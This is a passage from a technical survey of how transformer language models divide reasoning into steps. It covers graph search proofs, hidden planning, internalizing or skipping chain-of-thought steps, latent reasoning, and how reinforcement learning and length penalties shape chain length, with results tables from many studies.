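*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) works out how large a transformer must be to do this. A layer's size here is its number of attention heads times the length of its vectors times the numerical precision. If a graph has N nodes and many edges, a one-layer transformer needs a size that grows with N². With two layers, each needs a size of only about N·log N. The first layer copies the start of each edge to the position of its end, so the second can search for edges by their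 start. The size can't shrink much further, because the model has to keep track of which of the N nodes it has visited.

More layers let the model look ahead before it commits to a branch. Ma and Sojoudi proved that a transformer with k layers, for k of at least 3, can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead:

| Layers | Steps of lookahead |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 129 |

In the small example, the model needs only three layers to determine that node 3 leads to the goal, so it writes two nodes instead of six. Five layers are enough for the star with five arms. Deeper models can therefore write shorter searches, though not necessarily on every graph. A later section covers the minimum number of tokens a written search needs.

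Ma and Sojoudi also proved that a two-layer transformer learns depth-first search from written traces and applies it to graphs it hasn't seen. This result seems more hopeful than Saparov and colleagues' experiments, but the proof uses an idealized form of training, carefully selected traces, and vectors that grow with the graph.

In one forward pass, GPT-6 Astra was perfect on successive lookups but weak on sudoku. This may also be partly because choosing a step is harder than following one, and a sudoku solver often has to work out which cell to fill next.

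### Planning before the first written step

Word problems also require a choice of steps. Suppose a problem states that X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and asks for Y. A short solution computes X and Y but not E. To produce it, the model has to determine which quantities the answer depends on before it starts writing.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on generated school problems of this kind. Each problem's sentences came in random order, and the arithmetic was easy because every number was between 0 and 22. The training solutions contained only the necessary steps and no plan. The model solved 99% of new problems of the same kind. It almost never computed anything unnecessary, even on problems that needed more steps than any in training.

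The team then used simple classifiers to read the model's internal vectors at the end of the question, before it had written anything. The classifiers could tell whether a quantity was necessary with about 95% to 99.8% accuracy, depending on problem length. When the question came last, the model had already worked out which quantities depended on which others before reaching it, including dependencies that turned out to be irrelevant.

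Many mistakes began in this hidden plan. When the team replaced a problem's question with a different one, solutions sometimes included unnecessary quantities. In more than half of these cases, the classifier had labeled the quantity necessary. In wrong solutions, the first bad step was often a quantity that the model couldn't compute yet, and the model's internal vectors represented about half of these as ready to compute. Splitting the arithmetic into smaller steps can't fix these errors, because they occur before the arithmetic.

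Planning also explains why depth matters here even though the model writes out every calculation. A transformer with 16 layers and vectors of 576 numbers solved longer problems than one with 4 layers and vectors of 1,920, although the wide model was at least twice as large. To find out which quantities the answer depends on, a pass may have to follow several dependencies back from the question in sequence. A model could write these dependencies down too, as "Y needs X, and X needs nothing else", much like the backward path in the star. The models of Ye and colleagues never saw such plans in training and learned to solve the problems without writing them.

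### Learning the steps from rewards alone

In most of these experiments, the training data showed the model which steps to write. Reasoning models also learn through reinforcement learning, which can reward the final answer without specifying the steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when such training teaches a model to work step by step.

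The graph consists of two separate chains of n nodes each. The model receives the edges and a starting node and must name the last node of that node's chain. It may write any nodes along the way, and it finishes when it writes the last node of either chain. It gets a reward if that node is the correct one. Under a standard conjecture, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer in one step for chains of every length. A one-layer transformer can answer by writing the chain node by node.

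The model could also earn the reward inefficiently. If it mostly steps backward and only sometimes forward, it stays on the right chain and eventually reaches the end, but the detour can be arbitrarily long, and the reward doesn't penalize this. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that training still leads to the direct walk, provided that enough of the training problems start near the end of a chain. The model then also solves problems with longer walks than it has practiced. If problems that start near the end are too rare, the model's behavior barely changes even after exponentially long training.

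The easy problems matter because an untrained model rarely solves harder ones by taking the right steps. Suppose it takes the right next step 10% of the time. From a node next to the end, it earns the reward with one right step once in ten tries. From five nodes away, it takes five right steps in a row only once in 100,000 tries, and most of its other attempts end at one of the two last nodes more or less by chance. The reward then gives almost no information about whether any particular step was good.

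This fits the result of Abbe and colleagues that a scratchpad doesn't help if training rewards only the answer. When the starting node is next to the end of its chain, one edge gives the answer, so a mixture with enough such problems has a low globality degree. Once the model learns the single step on those problems, it can use that step on the others. Ran-Milo and colleagues also report that experiments with Qwen models on mathematical reasoning support the role of easy examples. Their proofs cover only one-layer models with a simplified form of attention. The chains in those proofs never branch, so the model has to learn to keep moving forward but never has to choose between promising branches.

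### Proof search

In a proof, several rules may apply at each step, and some lead nowhere. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) tested whether writing out the search for a proof helps. They generated more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. They fine-tuned open models of up to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families to decide whether a statement is true. One version of each model wrote a proof first, and the other gave its verdict directly. The models trained only on proofs of up to the median length and were tested on longer ones.

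The proofs came from a depth-first search that tries the alternatives in a fixed order, and they include its dead ends. A model that imitates this search avoids the hard step of predicting which alternative will succeed, but its chain has to contain all the failed attempts.

Models that wrote proofs were usually more accurate on two families with a wide variety of statements and fairly short proofs, but less accurate on two narrow families. One of the narrow families uses the pigeonhole principle, which states that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two pigeons. In the harder version that Tong and colleagues used, each pigeon fits only some of the holes, and the proofs can be exponentially long. On this version, a model with 7 billion parameters was up to 50 percentage points more accurate when it gave its verdict directly.

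When writing proofs, the models often failed to stop and so never reached a verdict, but they didn't generally give more wrong verdicts. A search can therefore fail because it takes too long, even when each choice is easy. A model that gives a verdict directly can be right by using a shortcut that proves nothing.

The models learned from finished proofs, not through reinforcement learning, and none was a frontier model, so the gap may be a different size in current reasoning systems. Tong and colleagues also scored only the verdicts. When they checked the proofs in Lean, some correct verdicts followed invalid steps, so the models found valid proofs less often than they reached correct verdicts.

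## Training models to skip steps or carry them out internally

Most of the models described so far learned their steps by *imitation*, or supervised fine-tuning on written examples. This training also teaches a model how much of the problem each step should cover. Suppose a textbook solution reads "x² − 5x + 6 = 0, so x = 2 or x = 3". The author factored the equation mentally and wrote only the result, so training pushes the model to write 2 straight after the equation. If the model can't find the roots in one forward pass, it learns to write a plausible-looking root.

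### Omitted steps in training text

*Mind the Gap* (2025) measured how such omissions affect training by deleting steps from MetaMathQA, a set of 395,000 worked math problems, and training models on what was left. The heaviest deletion lowered accuracy by up to 27.8%, and the models also learned more slowly.

They then tried to repair existing data. They took about 588,000 detailed solutions, deleted one to three steps from most of them, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter math model to find the gaps and write the missing steps. On held-out solutions, it found 78% of the gaps, and 78% of the gaps it reported were real. A general-purpose model ten times as large found 34% without this training.

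The team used the trained model to fill the gaps in MetaMathQA and in NuminaMath, a set of 859,000 solutions. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 43.9% on six math benchmarks after training on the original NuminaMath and 49.7% after training on the filled version. This gain of 5.8 points falls to 3.9 without AMC23, a small set of contest problems. Filling the gaps in MetaMathQA improved the same model's average by only 1.4 points, while Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B gained 3.4 points from the filled version of each set.

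The added steps came from a capable math model, so they might have helped wherever they were placed. To check this, the team also inserted steps at random places. This raised Qwen2.5-Math's average on NuminaMath by only 0.6 points, so it matters that the new steps go where something is missing.

### Pairs of operations without the single ones

A model trained on coarse steps might still take smaller ones when it needs them. In *Zipping the Thought*, Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tested this with chains of additions, subtractions and multiplications, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. Starting from 7, the operations "add 9, multiply by 3, subtract 4" give 16, 2 and 21. A full solution shows all three results. A solution in pairs shows (7 + 9) × 3 = 2, without showing 16. A third format also omits the first operation of each pair.

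The team trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on problems with 8, 16 or 24 operations and tested them on up to 104. The more operations a step covered, the more training the models needed to reach the same accuracy. When data was scarce, repeating 6,000 solutions 64 times helped models that wrote out both operations of a pair but hurt models that wrote out only one, which suggests that the latter had memorized solutions.

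Two models trained on pairs of operations could solve longer problems with an even number of operations, but did little better than guessing when the number was odd. An odd number leaves one operation over at the end. That step is easier than any in the training text, but the models had never seen an operation on its own. They learned to handle it through reinforcement learning on problems with an odd number of operations, with rewards only for correct answers.

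### Learning to skip steps

Larger steps can also be useful, since a shorter chain costs less and offers fewer chances for errors. In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) had models work out for themselves which steps they could merge:

1. The team trains a model on complete solutions, each with an instruction such as "Solve it in 4 steps".
2. It asks the model to solve the training problems again in one or two steps fewer.
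3. It keeps the shortened solutions that reach the right answer, mixes them with the complete ones, and trains a model on the mixture.
4. After five rounds of shortening and retraining, it trains a final model on the mixture without any instruction about the number of steps.

The tasks were rearranging equations written in unfamiliar symbols, adding numbers digit by digit, and following a list of turns to find the final direction. On the equations, only 8% of Llama 2 7B's solutions with one step fewer were right at first, and 3% of those with two fewer. These were enough to start from, and eventually more than 90% of the shortened solutions were right. On the other two tasks, the models initially ignored the requested number of steps, so the team added shortened examples made by hand, such as ones that add two columns at once.

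All the final models stayed at least 99% accurate on problems like those in training. The hardest test problems were much longer than those in training: equations that need at least nine steps instead of at most five, numbers of four to seven digits instead of at most three, and 21 to 30 turns instead of at most ten.

| Task | Model | Steps on familiar problems, before and after | Accuracy on the hardest problems, before and after |
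|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | Llama 2 7B | 3.2 → 2.4 | 7.9% → 8.1% |
| Equations | phi-3-mini | 3.2 → 2.8 | 4.1% → 11.1% |
| Addition | Llama 2 7B | 2.9 → 1.5 | 0% → 4.8% |
| Addition | phi-3-mini | 2.9 → 2.1 | 5.4% → 15.0% |
| Turns | Llama 2 7B | 7.0 → 6.5 | 42.0% → 51.8% |
| Turns | phi-3-mini | 7.0 → 6.1 | 62.7% → 73.9% |

Training just as long on complete solutions alone didn't produce these gains. Merging steps may help because it keeps the chain for a long problem closer to the lengths seen in training. But the gains are noisy. Llama's accuracy on the longest lists of turns dropped to 29.5% after the first round before recovering, and phi-3-mini's starting value of 62.7% has a standard deviation of 18 points across three runs.

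The complete solutions have to stay in the mixture. When phi-3-mini trained only on shortened ones, its accuracy on moderately harder equations was 93.7%, compared with 99.0% when it trained on both. It also did better when it chose which steps to merge, reaching 25.1% on the hardest additions without the handmade examples and 15.0% with them. The steps that a person would merge may therefore not be the ones that suit a model.

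### Stepwise internalization

Liu's models still write most of their steps. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) tried to remove the chain entirely. Their method, *stepwise internalization*, starts with a model that writes full reasoning and deletes tokens from the front of the chain while training continues. Take 12 × 34, with every number written units first. The partial products 48 and 360 appear as "8 4" and "0 6 3", and the answer, 408, as "8 0 4":

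| Tokens deleted | Chain the model learns to write | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | nothing | 8 0 4 |

At each stage, the model has to do only slightly more work internally than before. For the multiplications, the team deleted eight tokens per *epoch*, one pass through all 808,000 training problems. GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 117 million parameters, reached these accuracies:

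| Digits | Tokens in the full chain | Full chain | Trained on answers only | Chain internalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 46 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 74 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 × 7 | 148 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 × 9 | 246 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

On nine-digit problems, the model that internalized its steps was 11 times as fast as the one that wrote them out. Training method mattered more than size, since a model with 2 billion parameters trained only on answers got 90% of the five-digit problems right. With 11 digits, GPT-2 Small could no longer internalize the whole chain, but with part of the chain removed it still got more than 70% right at four times the speed of the full chain. Each model was trained and tested on numbers of a single length, so the scores don't measure performance on longer numbers.

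The method worked less well on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems:

| Model | Full chain | Trained on answers only | Chain internalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41% | 13% | 30% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44% | 17% | 35% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 74% | 28% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 38% | 51% |

All four models lost accuracy compared with the full chain. The benefit also didn't grow steadily with model size, since Phi-3 gained only three points over direct training.

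Deletion can also destroy what the model has learned. When Deng and colleagues deleted 16 tokens per epoch instead of eight on seven-digit problems, training never converged. Even at eight, accuracy briefly fell to zero before recovering. Recovery depended on resetting the optimizer (the program that adjusts the weights) after each deletion and occasionally deleting a few tokens ahead of schedule. Two runs on nine-digit problems differed only in their random starting point, but one solved the task and the other failed.

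Deleting tokens from the end of the chain worked much worse than deleting them from the front. The last tokens depend on the earlier ones, and only a few positions lie between them and the answer. A model can spread the computation for the first tokens over all the positions of the question, as the two-layer model of Bai and colleagues did when it computed its digit products in advance.

Longer chains take more training to remove. At eight tokens per epoch, removing 246 tokens takes 31 epochs, or about 25 million training examples. The chain for multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, so the deletion schedule does too.

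### Dropping a chunk if the answer survives

Deng's schedule deletes tokens in order, whether or not the model can do without them. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Skip-Thinking*, test whether the model needs each part of the chain before deleting it. They train a small model on solutions written by a much larger one and cut each solution into two or four chunks. Then they leave out one chunk and let the small model continue from the next. They drop the chunk from the training text only if the model still reaches the right answer.

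With this training, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters worked about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast on arithmetic and 1.9 times as fast on tracking swapped objects. On all seven tasks, it was at least as accurate as when it wrote every chunk. It was only 1.08 times as fast at joining the last letters of several words, because it kept nearly all its steps. Leaving out every chunk on that task cut accuracy from 25.3% to 11.3%.

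In principle, this directly tests which steps fit into a forward pass. If the model gets the answer wrong without a chunk, that chunk is probably too large to merge into its neighbors. But the model may still answer correctly because the chunk contained no computation, and Chen and colleagues point out that many dropped chunks are summaries or transitions. It may also guess correctly, which happens half the time on the yes-or-no questions in one of their tasks, or remember answers to problems it trained on.

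The results on the other six tasks also weaken the test, because leaving out all the chunks changed GPT-2's accuracy by less than one point, so the written steps were hardly helping. When Chen and colleagues applied stepwise internalization to GPT-2 on the same seven tasks, the model scored lower than with ordinary training on every one and got none of the last-letter problems right.

### Depth limits and shortcuts

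Twelve layers can replace 246 tokens of multiplication because a model can compute all 81 digit products at once. Internalization is more limited when operations must be done in order. The eight-layer model of He and colleagues could follow about 110 rearrangements in one pass, so it would need to write a running result at least once every hundred or so, and its chain would still grow in proportion to the sequence.

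Sometimes models can merge far fewer steps. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), models learned to evaluate arithmetic expressions with 20 operations in chains of various lengths. With 19 or 20 steps, a model did as well alone as when an outside checker picked each next step from 16 suggestions. With 18 steps, its accuracy was sharply lower.

Even below the limit, training may not teach the model to carry out the deleted step. Training rewards only the remaining text, which a model can often produce by a rule that happens to work on the training problems. The random graphs of Abbe and colleagues allowed such a shortcut because well-connected nodes are usually linked. A shortcut and an internalized step can both give high accuracy on familiar problems, so the test has to include longer problems or ones in which the shortcut gives the wrong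 answer.

### Do latent steps compute anything?

Latent steps could raise the depth limit, since each one is another run through all the layers. In *Coconut*, a method by Shibo Hao and colleagues, the vector from the model's last layer becomes its next input, and training gradually replaces written steps with such vectors. *CODI* trains the model to compress its own written reasoning into such vectors. Researchers also hope that a vector can hold several possible next steps at once, known as *superposition*, instead of committing the model to one as a written token does.

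Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, tested whether models use these steps. Their main task was ProsQA, in which a model follows links between invented categories and chooses between two possible answers. Hao's team had designed it to require a search through several paths. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained Coconut models and then removed the latent steps:

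| Model | With latent steps | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2 135M, fine-tuned | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, fine-tuned | 100% | 100% |
| 2 layers, trained from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 8 layers, trained from scratch | 95.2% | 53.0% |
| 12 layers, trained from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

The fine-tuned models, which had been pretrained on ordinary text before training on ProsQA, barely needed the latent steps. When the team converted the vectors into words, the final answer was the most likely word at the first latent step. The models apparently solved the problem in one pass and carried the answer through the remaining steps.

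The models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the task did depend on the latent steps. Their vectors gave most weight to the correct next node and some to its wrong neighbors, as expected under superposition. Width mattered more than depth. Among models with about 15 million parameters, one with 2 layers and 768-dimensional vectors got 96.0% right, while one with 12 layers and 320-dimensional vectors got 72.4%. The deep model still got 70.0% without latent steps, so it probably did most of its search within a single pass.

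Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found that the importance of latent steps depends heavily on the task. They trained GPT-2 Small on ProsQA and, separately, on the GSM8K word problems. On ProsQA, removing the latent steps again made almost no difference to Coconut or CODI. On the word problems, Coconut's accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% and CODI's from 41.8% to 25.6%. Some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format, since by the end of its training Coconut always had latent steps. But a second experiment also suggested that the latent steps matter on word problems. When the team ran the models on one problem and inserted the latent vectors from another, the output moved strongly toward the other problem's answer.

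The same study included a control model that used fixed filler tokens instead of latent steps, so no result passed from one step to the next. It scored 26.4% on the word problems, nine points below Coconut, which suggests that feeding the vectors back helps. GPT-2 with written reasoning scored 41.9%, about the same as CODI.

Aswal and colleagues also cast doubt on an earlier sign of step-by-step work, which was that researchers could read intermediate results from the latent vectors. Such results appeared more often in the control model than in CODI, although the control passes nothing from one latent step to the next. None of the models had latent steps that reliably matched the written steps in order.

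Other experiments that alter the latent vectors also suggest that the vectors don't work like a chain of thought written line by line. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, changed one step at a time in Coconut and CODI and found that some steps influenced the answer far more than others. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) found that the early steps had the most control. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) argues that in chess, latent training improves the model's weights rather than giving it a scratchpad.

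Part of the problem may be that the training signal gives little guidance on what each latent step should do. Coconut learns its latent steps from the text that remains, and CODI learns them from the written reasoning as a whole. *SIM-CoT* (2025) instead gives each latent step its own target, and its developers report that this makes training more stable. Like the running sums that Bai and colleagues supplied for multiplication, these targets have to be known in advance.

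## How finely reasoning models divide their work after reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, unlike in imitation, a model writes its own solutions, so it can settle on step sizes that suit it. Rewarding correct answers favors steps small enough to be reliable, while token limits and length penalties favor fewer, larger steps.

### The price of a token

Suppose a problem takes W operations, and each step covers k of them, uses c tokens and fails with probability ε(k). If the errors are independent, the chance of a right answer is P = (1 − ε(k))^(W/k), and the chain takes T = c·W/k tokens. If training penalizes each token by λ, it favors the step size k with the highest P − λT.

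The numbers in this example are invented. The problem has 120 operations, every step takes 20 tokens, and the error rate climbs steeply beyond three operations per step. A right answer is worth 100 points.

| Operations per step | Error per step | Tokens | Chance of a right answer | Score at 1 point per 100 tokens | Score at 10 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 2,400 | 94.2% | 70.2 | −145.8 |
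| 2 | 0.08% | 1,200 | 95.3% | 83.3 | −24.7 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 800 | 92.3% | 84.3 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 1% | 600 | 74.0% | 68.0 | 14.0 |
| 6 | 5% | 400 | 35.8% | 31.8 | −4.2 |

With no penalty for tokens, steps of two operations work best. Single-operation steps are slightly more reliable, but the model has to get twice as many of them right. With a penalty of one point per 100 tokens, the best step covers three operations. At ten points per 100 tokens it covers four, and the model gets a quarter of its answers wrong. A hard limit on tokens also favors larger steps. With at most 1,000 tokens, chains with the two smallest step sizes never reach an answer, and with 500 only the chain with the largest steps fits.

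In practice, training methods penalize length in several ways. *ShorterBetter* (2025) describes some that reward responses for staying close to a fixed token budget and others that compare each response with other attempts at the same question. Its own method uses the length of the shortest correct attempt as the target, so a short wrong answer never sets the target.

*When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the reward for brevity depend on a question's difficulty. A wrong answer earns no bonus for brevity. A correct one earns a bonus multiplied by e^(−αT/τ), where T is the response's length, τ is the average length of a reference model's attempts at the question, and α is 0.9 times that model's success rate. If the reference model always solves the question, halving a response of average length raises the factor from 0.41 to 0.64. If it succeeds one time in ten, the same cut raises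 the factor only from 0.91 to 0.96, so the model gains little by shortening its response to a hard question.

A token limit applied only at inference works differently, because the model had no chance to adapt its steps to it during training. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that raising a limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and harmed none. On another test, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 improved none of 1,319 answers and lengthened them by only 2.9 tokens on average, because the model was already finishing its chains.

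### Problems that need long chains

For some problems, no training method can push the chain below a certain length. Tomlinson and colleagues proved this for three problems using BAPO, the model of limited bandwidth from the first section:

- *Majority*: does a string have more ones than zeros?
- *Triplet matching*: do two numbers in a list add up with the last one to a multiple of m?
- *Reachability*: does a network of one-way links contain a path from one given node to another?

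With fixed bandwidth, the number of chain tokens has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the string or list, or to the number of links. The proof assumes a much shorter chain and constructs two inputs that it can't tell apart:

1. Cut the input into a prefix and a suffix, and write many versions of the prefix. All of them contain the same decoys, which are tokens that the attention function prefers to the ones that differ.
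2. The prefix summary has *a* bits, so it can take only 2^a values. With more versions than that, two of them must have the same summary.
3. Give these two the same suffix. For the first chain token, the model then has the same summary, the same decoys and the same suffix in both cases, so it writes the same token. The same holds for every later token, including the answer.
4. The versions are so different that, for any two, some suffix makes the right answers differ. The model therefore gets one of them wrong.

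A longer chain needs more decoys to absorb its attention, and the input has room for enough of them only when the chain is short relative to the input.

Tomlinson and colleagues also looked for chains that come close to these minimums. In triplet matching, for each number, the chain writes the value that would complete the triple. Checking whether that value is in the list takes only a lookup by content, so a number of tokens proportional to the list's length is enough. For majority, the chain keeps a running count, which takes about n·log n tokens if written in binary. For reachability, their search takes up to about n² tokens for n nodes, which matches the minimum only if the network is dense. Following k pointers through a table takes k tokens, regardless of the table's length.

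These results describe how the number of tokens needed grows with input length, so they don't give the number needed for a list of 100 items. But they imply that any fixed number of tokens will be too few once the input is long enough. Computation also grows faster than the length of the chain, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones.

The group tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on inputs of 5 to 101 items, with 500 problems per size. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2's accuracy quickly fell to chance as the inputs grew. Its accuracy was almost perfect at every reasoning setting from low to high, and its token use grew about linearly with input size. Gemini used far more tokens, reaching 8,000 to 9,000 for majority and triplet matching at 101 items, but solved only about 75% of the largest majority problems.

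To limit the amount of reasoning, the group turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asked for written reasoning of exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On triplet matching and reachability, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy at larger sizes, while 200 words gave nearly perfect scores at 101 items. On majority, written reasoning helped little because of the refusals described earlier.

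### A minimum length for each question

*How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (Lee, Che and Peng, 2025) proposes that every question has a *token complexity*, a minimum response length for a given model. Under this hypothesis, the model answers correctly if its response has at least that many tokens and wrongly if it has fewer, whatever the style of the response.

They tested this with 31 prompts, which included "Be concise", "Only use numbers or equations", "Do not use proper grammar" and limits on words or steps. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and two smaller ones, none of them a reasoning model. On 500 university-level multiple-choice math questions, GPT-4o did as follows:

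| Prompt | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 586 | 81% |
| Be concise | 415 | 80% |
| Only numbers or equations | 222 | 79% |
| No proper grammar | 189 | 79% |
| Only bullet points | 185 | 75% |
| Only the final answer | 10 | 42% |

Most of the tokens in the longest responses were therefore wording rather than calculation. Removing two thirds of them lowered accuracy by two points, because the calculations remained. Accuracy fell sharply only when the steps themselves had to be cut.

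For each question, Lee, Che and Peng then chose the token threshold that best separated right from wrong answers across the 31 prompts. On one question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed about 53 tokens, and this threshold correctly classified the answers to all but two prompts. Across all models and three sets of math questions, the thresholds classified 90% to 97% of the answers correctly.

This figure overstates the evidence because each threshold was fitted to the same 31 answers it then classified. If a model answers a question correctly under 29 of the 31 prompts and slips at random on the other two, the best threshold will classify at least 94% of the answers correctly even if length plays no part. The collapse in the last row of the table is better evidence for a minimum length, although it doesn't show that the minimum is sharp.

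Lee, Che and Peng also calculated how short responses could be if a model used just enough tokens on each question. On a set of 500 competition problems, GPT-4o could have kept its accuracy with an average of 172 tokens instead of 635, while the instruction "Be concise" only reduced the average to 505. They conclude that a chain's length matters far more than its composition, except when the chain has no real content, such as blank space. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) argue that a chain's content matters and its length doesn't. The two positions are less opposed than they seem, because a short response doesn't have enough space for the steps.

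### Accuracy that rises and then falls

A chain of thought can be too long as well as too short, since several studies have found that accuracy peaks at some length and then declines. In *Critical Thinking*, Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025) ran 15 models on ten tasks, such as tracking swapped objects and evaluating nested formulas, and sorted the responses by length. Each combination of model and task had a length at which accuracy was highest, including for models trained with reinforcement learning, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek R1.

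The same pattern appears in repeated attempts at a single question. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that on math benchmarks, the shortest of several attempts was right 2 to 16 percentage points more often than a random one. Across all its benchmarks, the longest was right 5 to 19 points less often.

A model that makes a mistake and notices a contradiction goes back and tries again, which makes the response longer. A link between length and errors therefore doesn't show that smaller steps cause errors. Length hardly matters when a problem is very easy or very hard. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1 always multiplied numbers of up to six digits correctly and almost always failed with more than twelve, however long it reasoned.

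Researchers have to set the step size themselves to separate cause from effect. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *When More is Less*, using small GPT-2 models of 6 and 9 layers on synthetic arithmetic. Accuracy rose and then fell as each step covered more operations, because very small steps made the chain long enough for errors to accumulate and very large steps were too hard. The best chain was longer for harder problems and shorter for more capable models, which can handle larger steps. Wu and colleagues also found that chains became shorter during reinforcement learning as accuracy improved.

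Gan, Hao and Liu (2025), in *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?*, tracked chain length during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5 7B settled on longer chains for harder math problems. Within the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, stronger models settled on shorter chains. Five training algorithms led to similar lengths for the same model and task, so length seems to depend more on the model and task than on the algorithm. Gan, Hao and Liu explain this with an analogy to overfitting, in which a long chain adapts too closely to the details of one question. Accumulating errors would explain the same observations with fewer assumptions.

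A third account predicts the best step size from the number of options at each step. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat a step as a choice among m options and derive an error bound that grows with m^(2/d), where d is the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary. The bound for a whole chain is the sum over its steps. For a question with 1,024 possible answers and d = 3, this gives:

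| Steps | Options per step | Error bound (relative) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 101.6 |
| 2 | 32 | 20.2 |
| 5 | 4 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 2 | 15.9 |

The best number of options is e^(d/2), which is about 4.5 here but about 22,000 at d = 20, where splitting a choice among 1,024 answers would only make the bound worse. The theory also leaves out serial depth and lookup. Written reasoning helps greatly on competition problems whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000, mainly because the answer takes a long calculation, not because there are many possible answers.

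### What length reduction removes

A method that shortens chains can remove wording, repetition or computation, but only removing computation makes the steps larger. The clearest case of repetition is in code generation. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEER*, gave open reasoning models up to 16,384 tokens per programming problem. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 ran out of tokens on 52.7% of the problems in one benchmark. Of 3,298 such failures across all models, 86.4% were loops, in which the same stretch of text recurred at least 20 times. The team then trained the 7-billion-parameter model on its own shortest correct solutions, leaving out unusually long ones. Its chains became 34.6% shorter on average, and its accuracy stayed the same or rose.

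*TokenSkip* (2025) trains models to leave out the less important words within each step. In *SKIP*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead look for the point where the rest of the chain becomes unnecessary. After each sentence, they insert "The answer is" and let the model complete it. If the answer changes from wrong to right and stays right, they train the model to prefer the shorter chain that stops where the answer became right. They compared this with C3oT, in which a stronger model rewrites the chains more concisely.

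The table shows results for these methods on the GSM8K word problems, and for three other methods on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Shim and colleagues measured the AIME results with small models (1.5 billion parameters) and counted a problem as solved if at least one of three attempts was right. LC-R1 keeps only the part of a chain that is enough to reach the answer, and ThinkPrune tightens a token limit in stages.

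| Method | Model and test | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenSkip | Qwen2.5 14B, GSM8K | 313 → 181 | down by less than 0.4% |
| SKIP | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 240 → 119 | 85.5% → 84.4% |
| C3oT | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 240 → 109 | 85.5% → 77.2% |
| LC-R1 | R1 Distill 1.5B, AIME | 14,195 → 7,972 | 46% → 36% |
| ThinkPrune | R1 Distill 1.5B, AIME | 14,195 → 6,236 | 46% → 46% |
| When2Think | R1 Distill 1.5B, AIME | 14,195 → 10,236 | 46% → 56% |

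SKIP and C3oT produce chains of nearly the same length, but C3oT loses eight points of accuracy and SKIP loses one. Which tokens a method removes therefore matters more than how many. SKIP loses more accuracy on harder problems with a weaker model. On competition-style math, it shortened Llama 3.2 3B's chains from 503 to 322 tokens, and accuracy fell from 47.2% to 43.8%.

Some of the steps after the stopping point, which Lin and colleagues call redundant, may contain real computation. In their example, the model can answer after the second step because only a simple calculation remains, which it does in its layers without writing it out. Training it to stop there merges the last steps into one, so SKIP removes repetition but also enlarges the final step. The test with "The answer is" at least checks that the model can do the larger step in one forward pass.

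The AIME figures are less certain because the competition has only 30 problems, so a ten-point difference is just three problems. The methods also used different training data. Still, ThinkPrune used less than half the original tokens without losing accuracy, so much of the original text was unnecessary. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that training a model to prefer shorter responses mostly shortened the wrong ones, which had been much longer than the right ones. A large drop in average length can therefore leave the steps of correct solutions almost unchanged.

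### Tokens per operation

Step size is harder to measure than chain length because a chain mixes new operations with restatement and checking. Dividing tokens by operations gives a rough figure. Gemini's 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for 101 items come to 80 or 90 per item, while GPT-5.2 needed only about two written words per item for triplet matching and reachability. So Gemini's chains probably contained a lot of checking or several attempts, and their length is a poor measure of how much each step covered.

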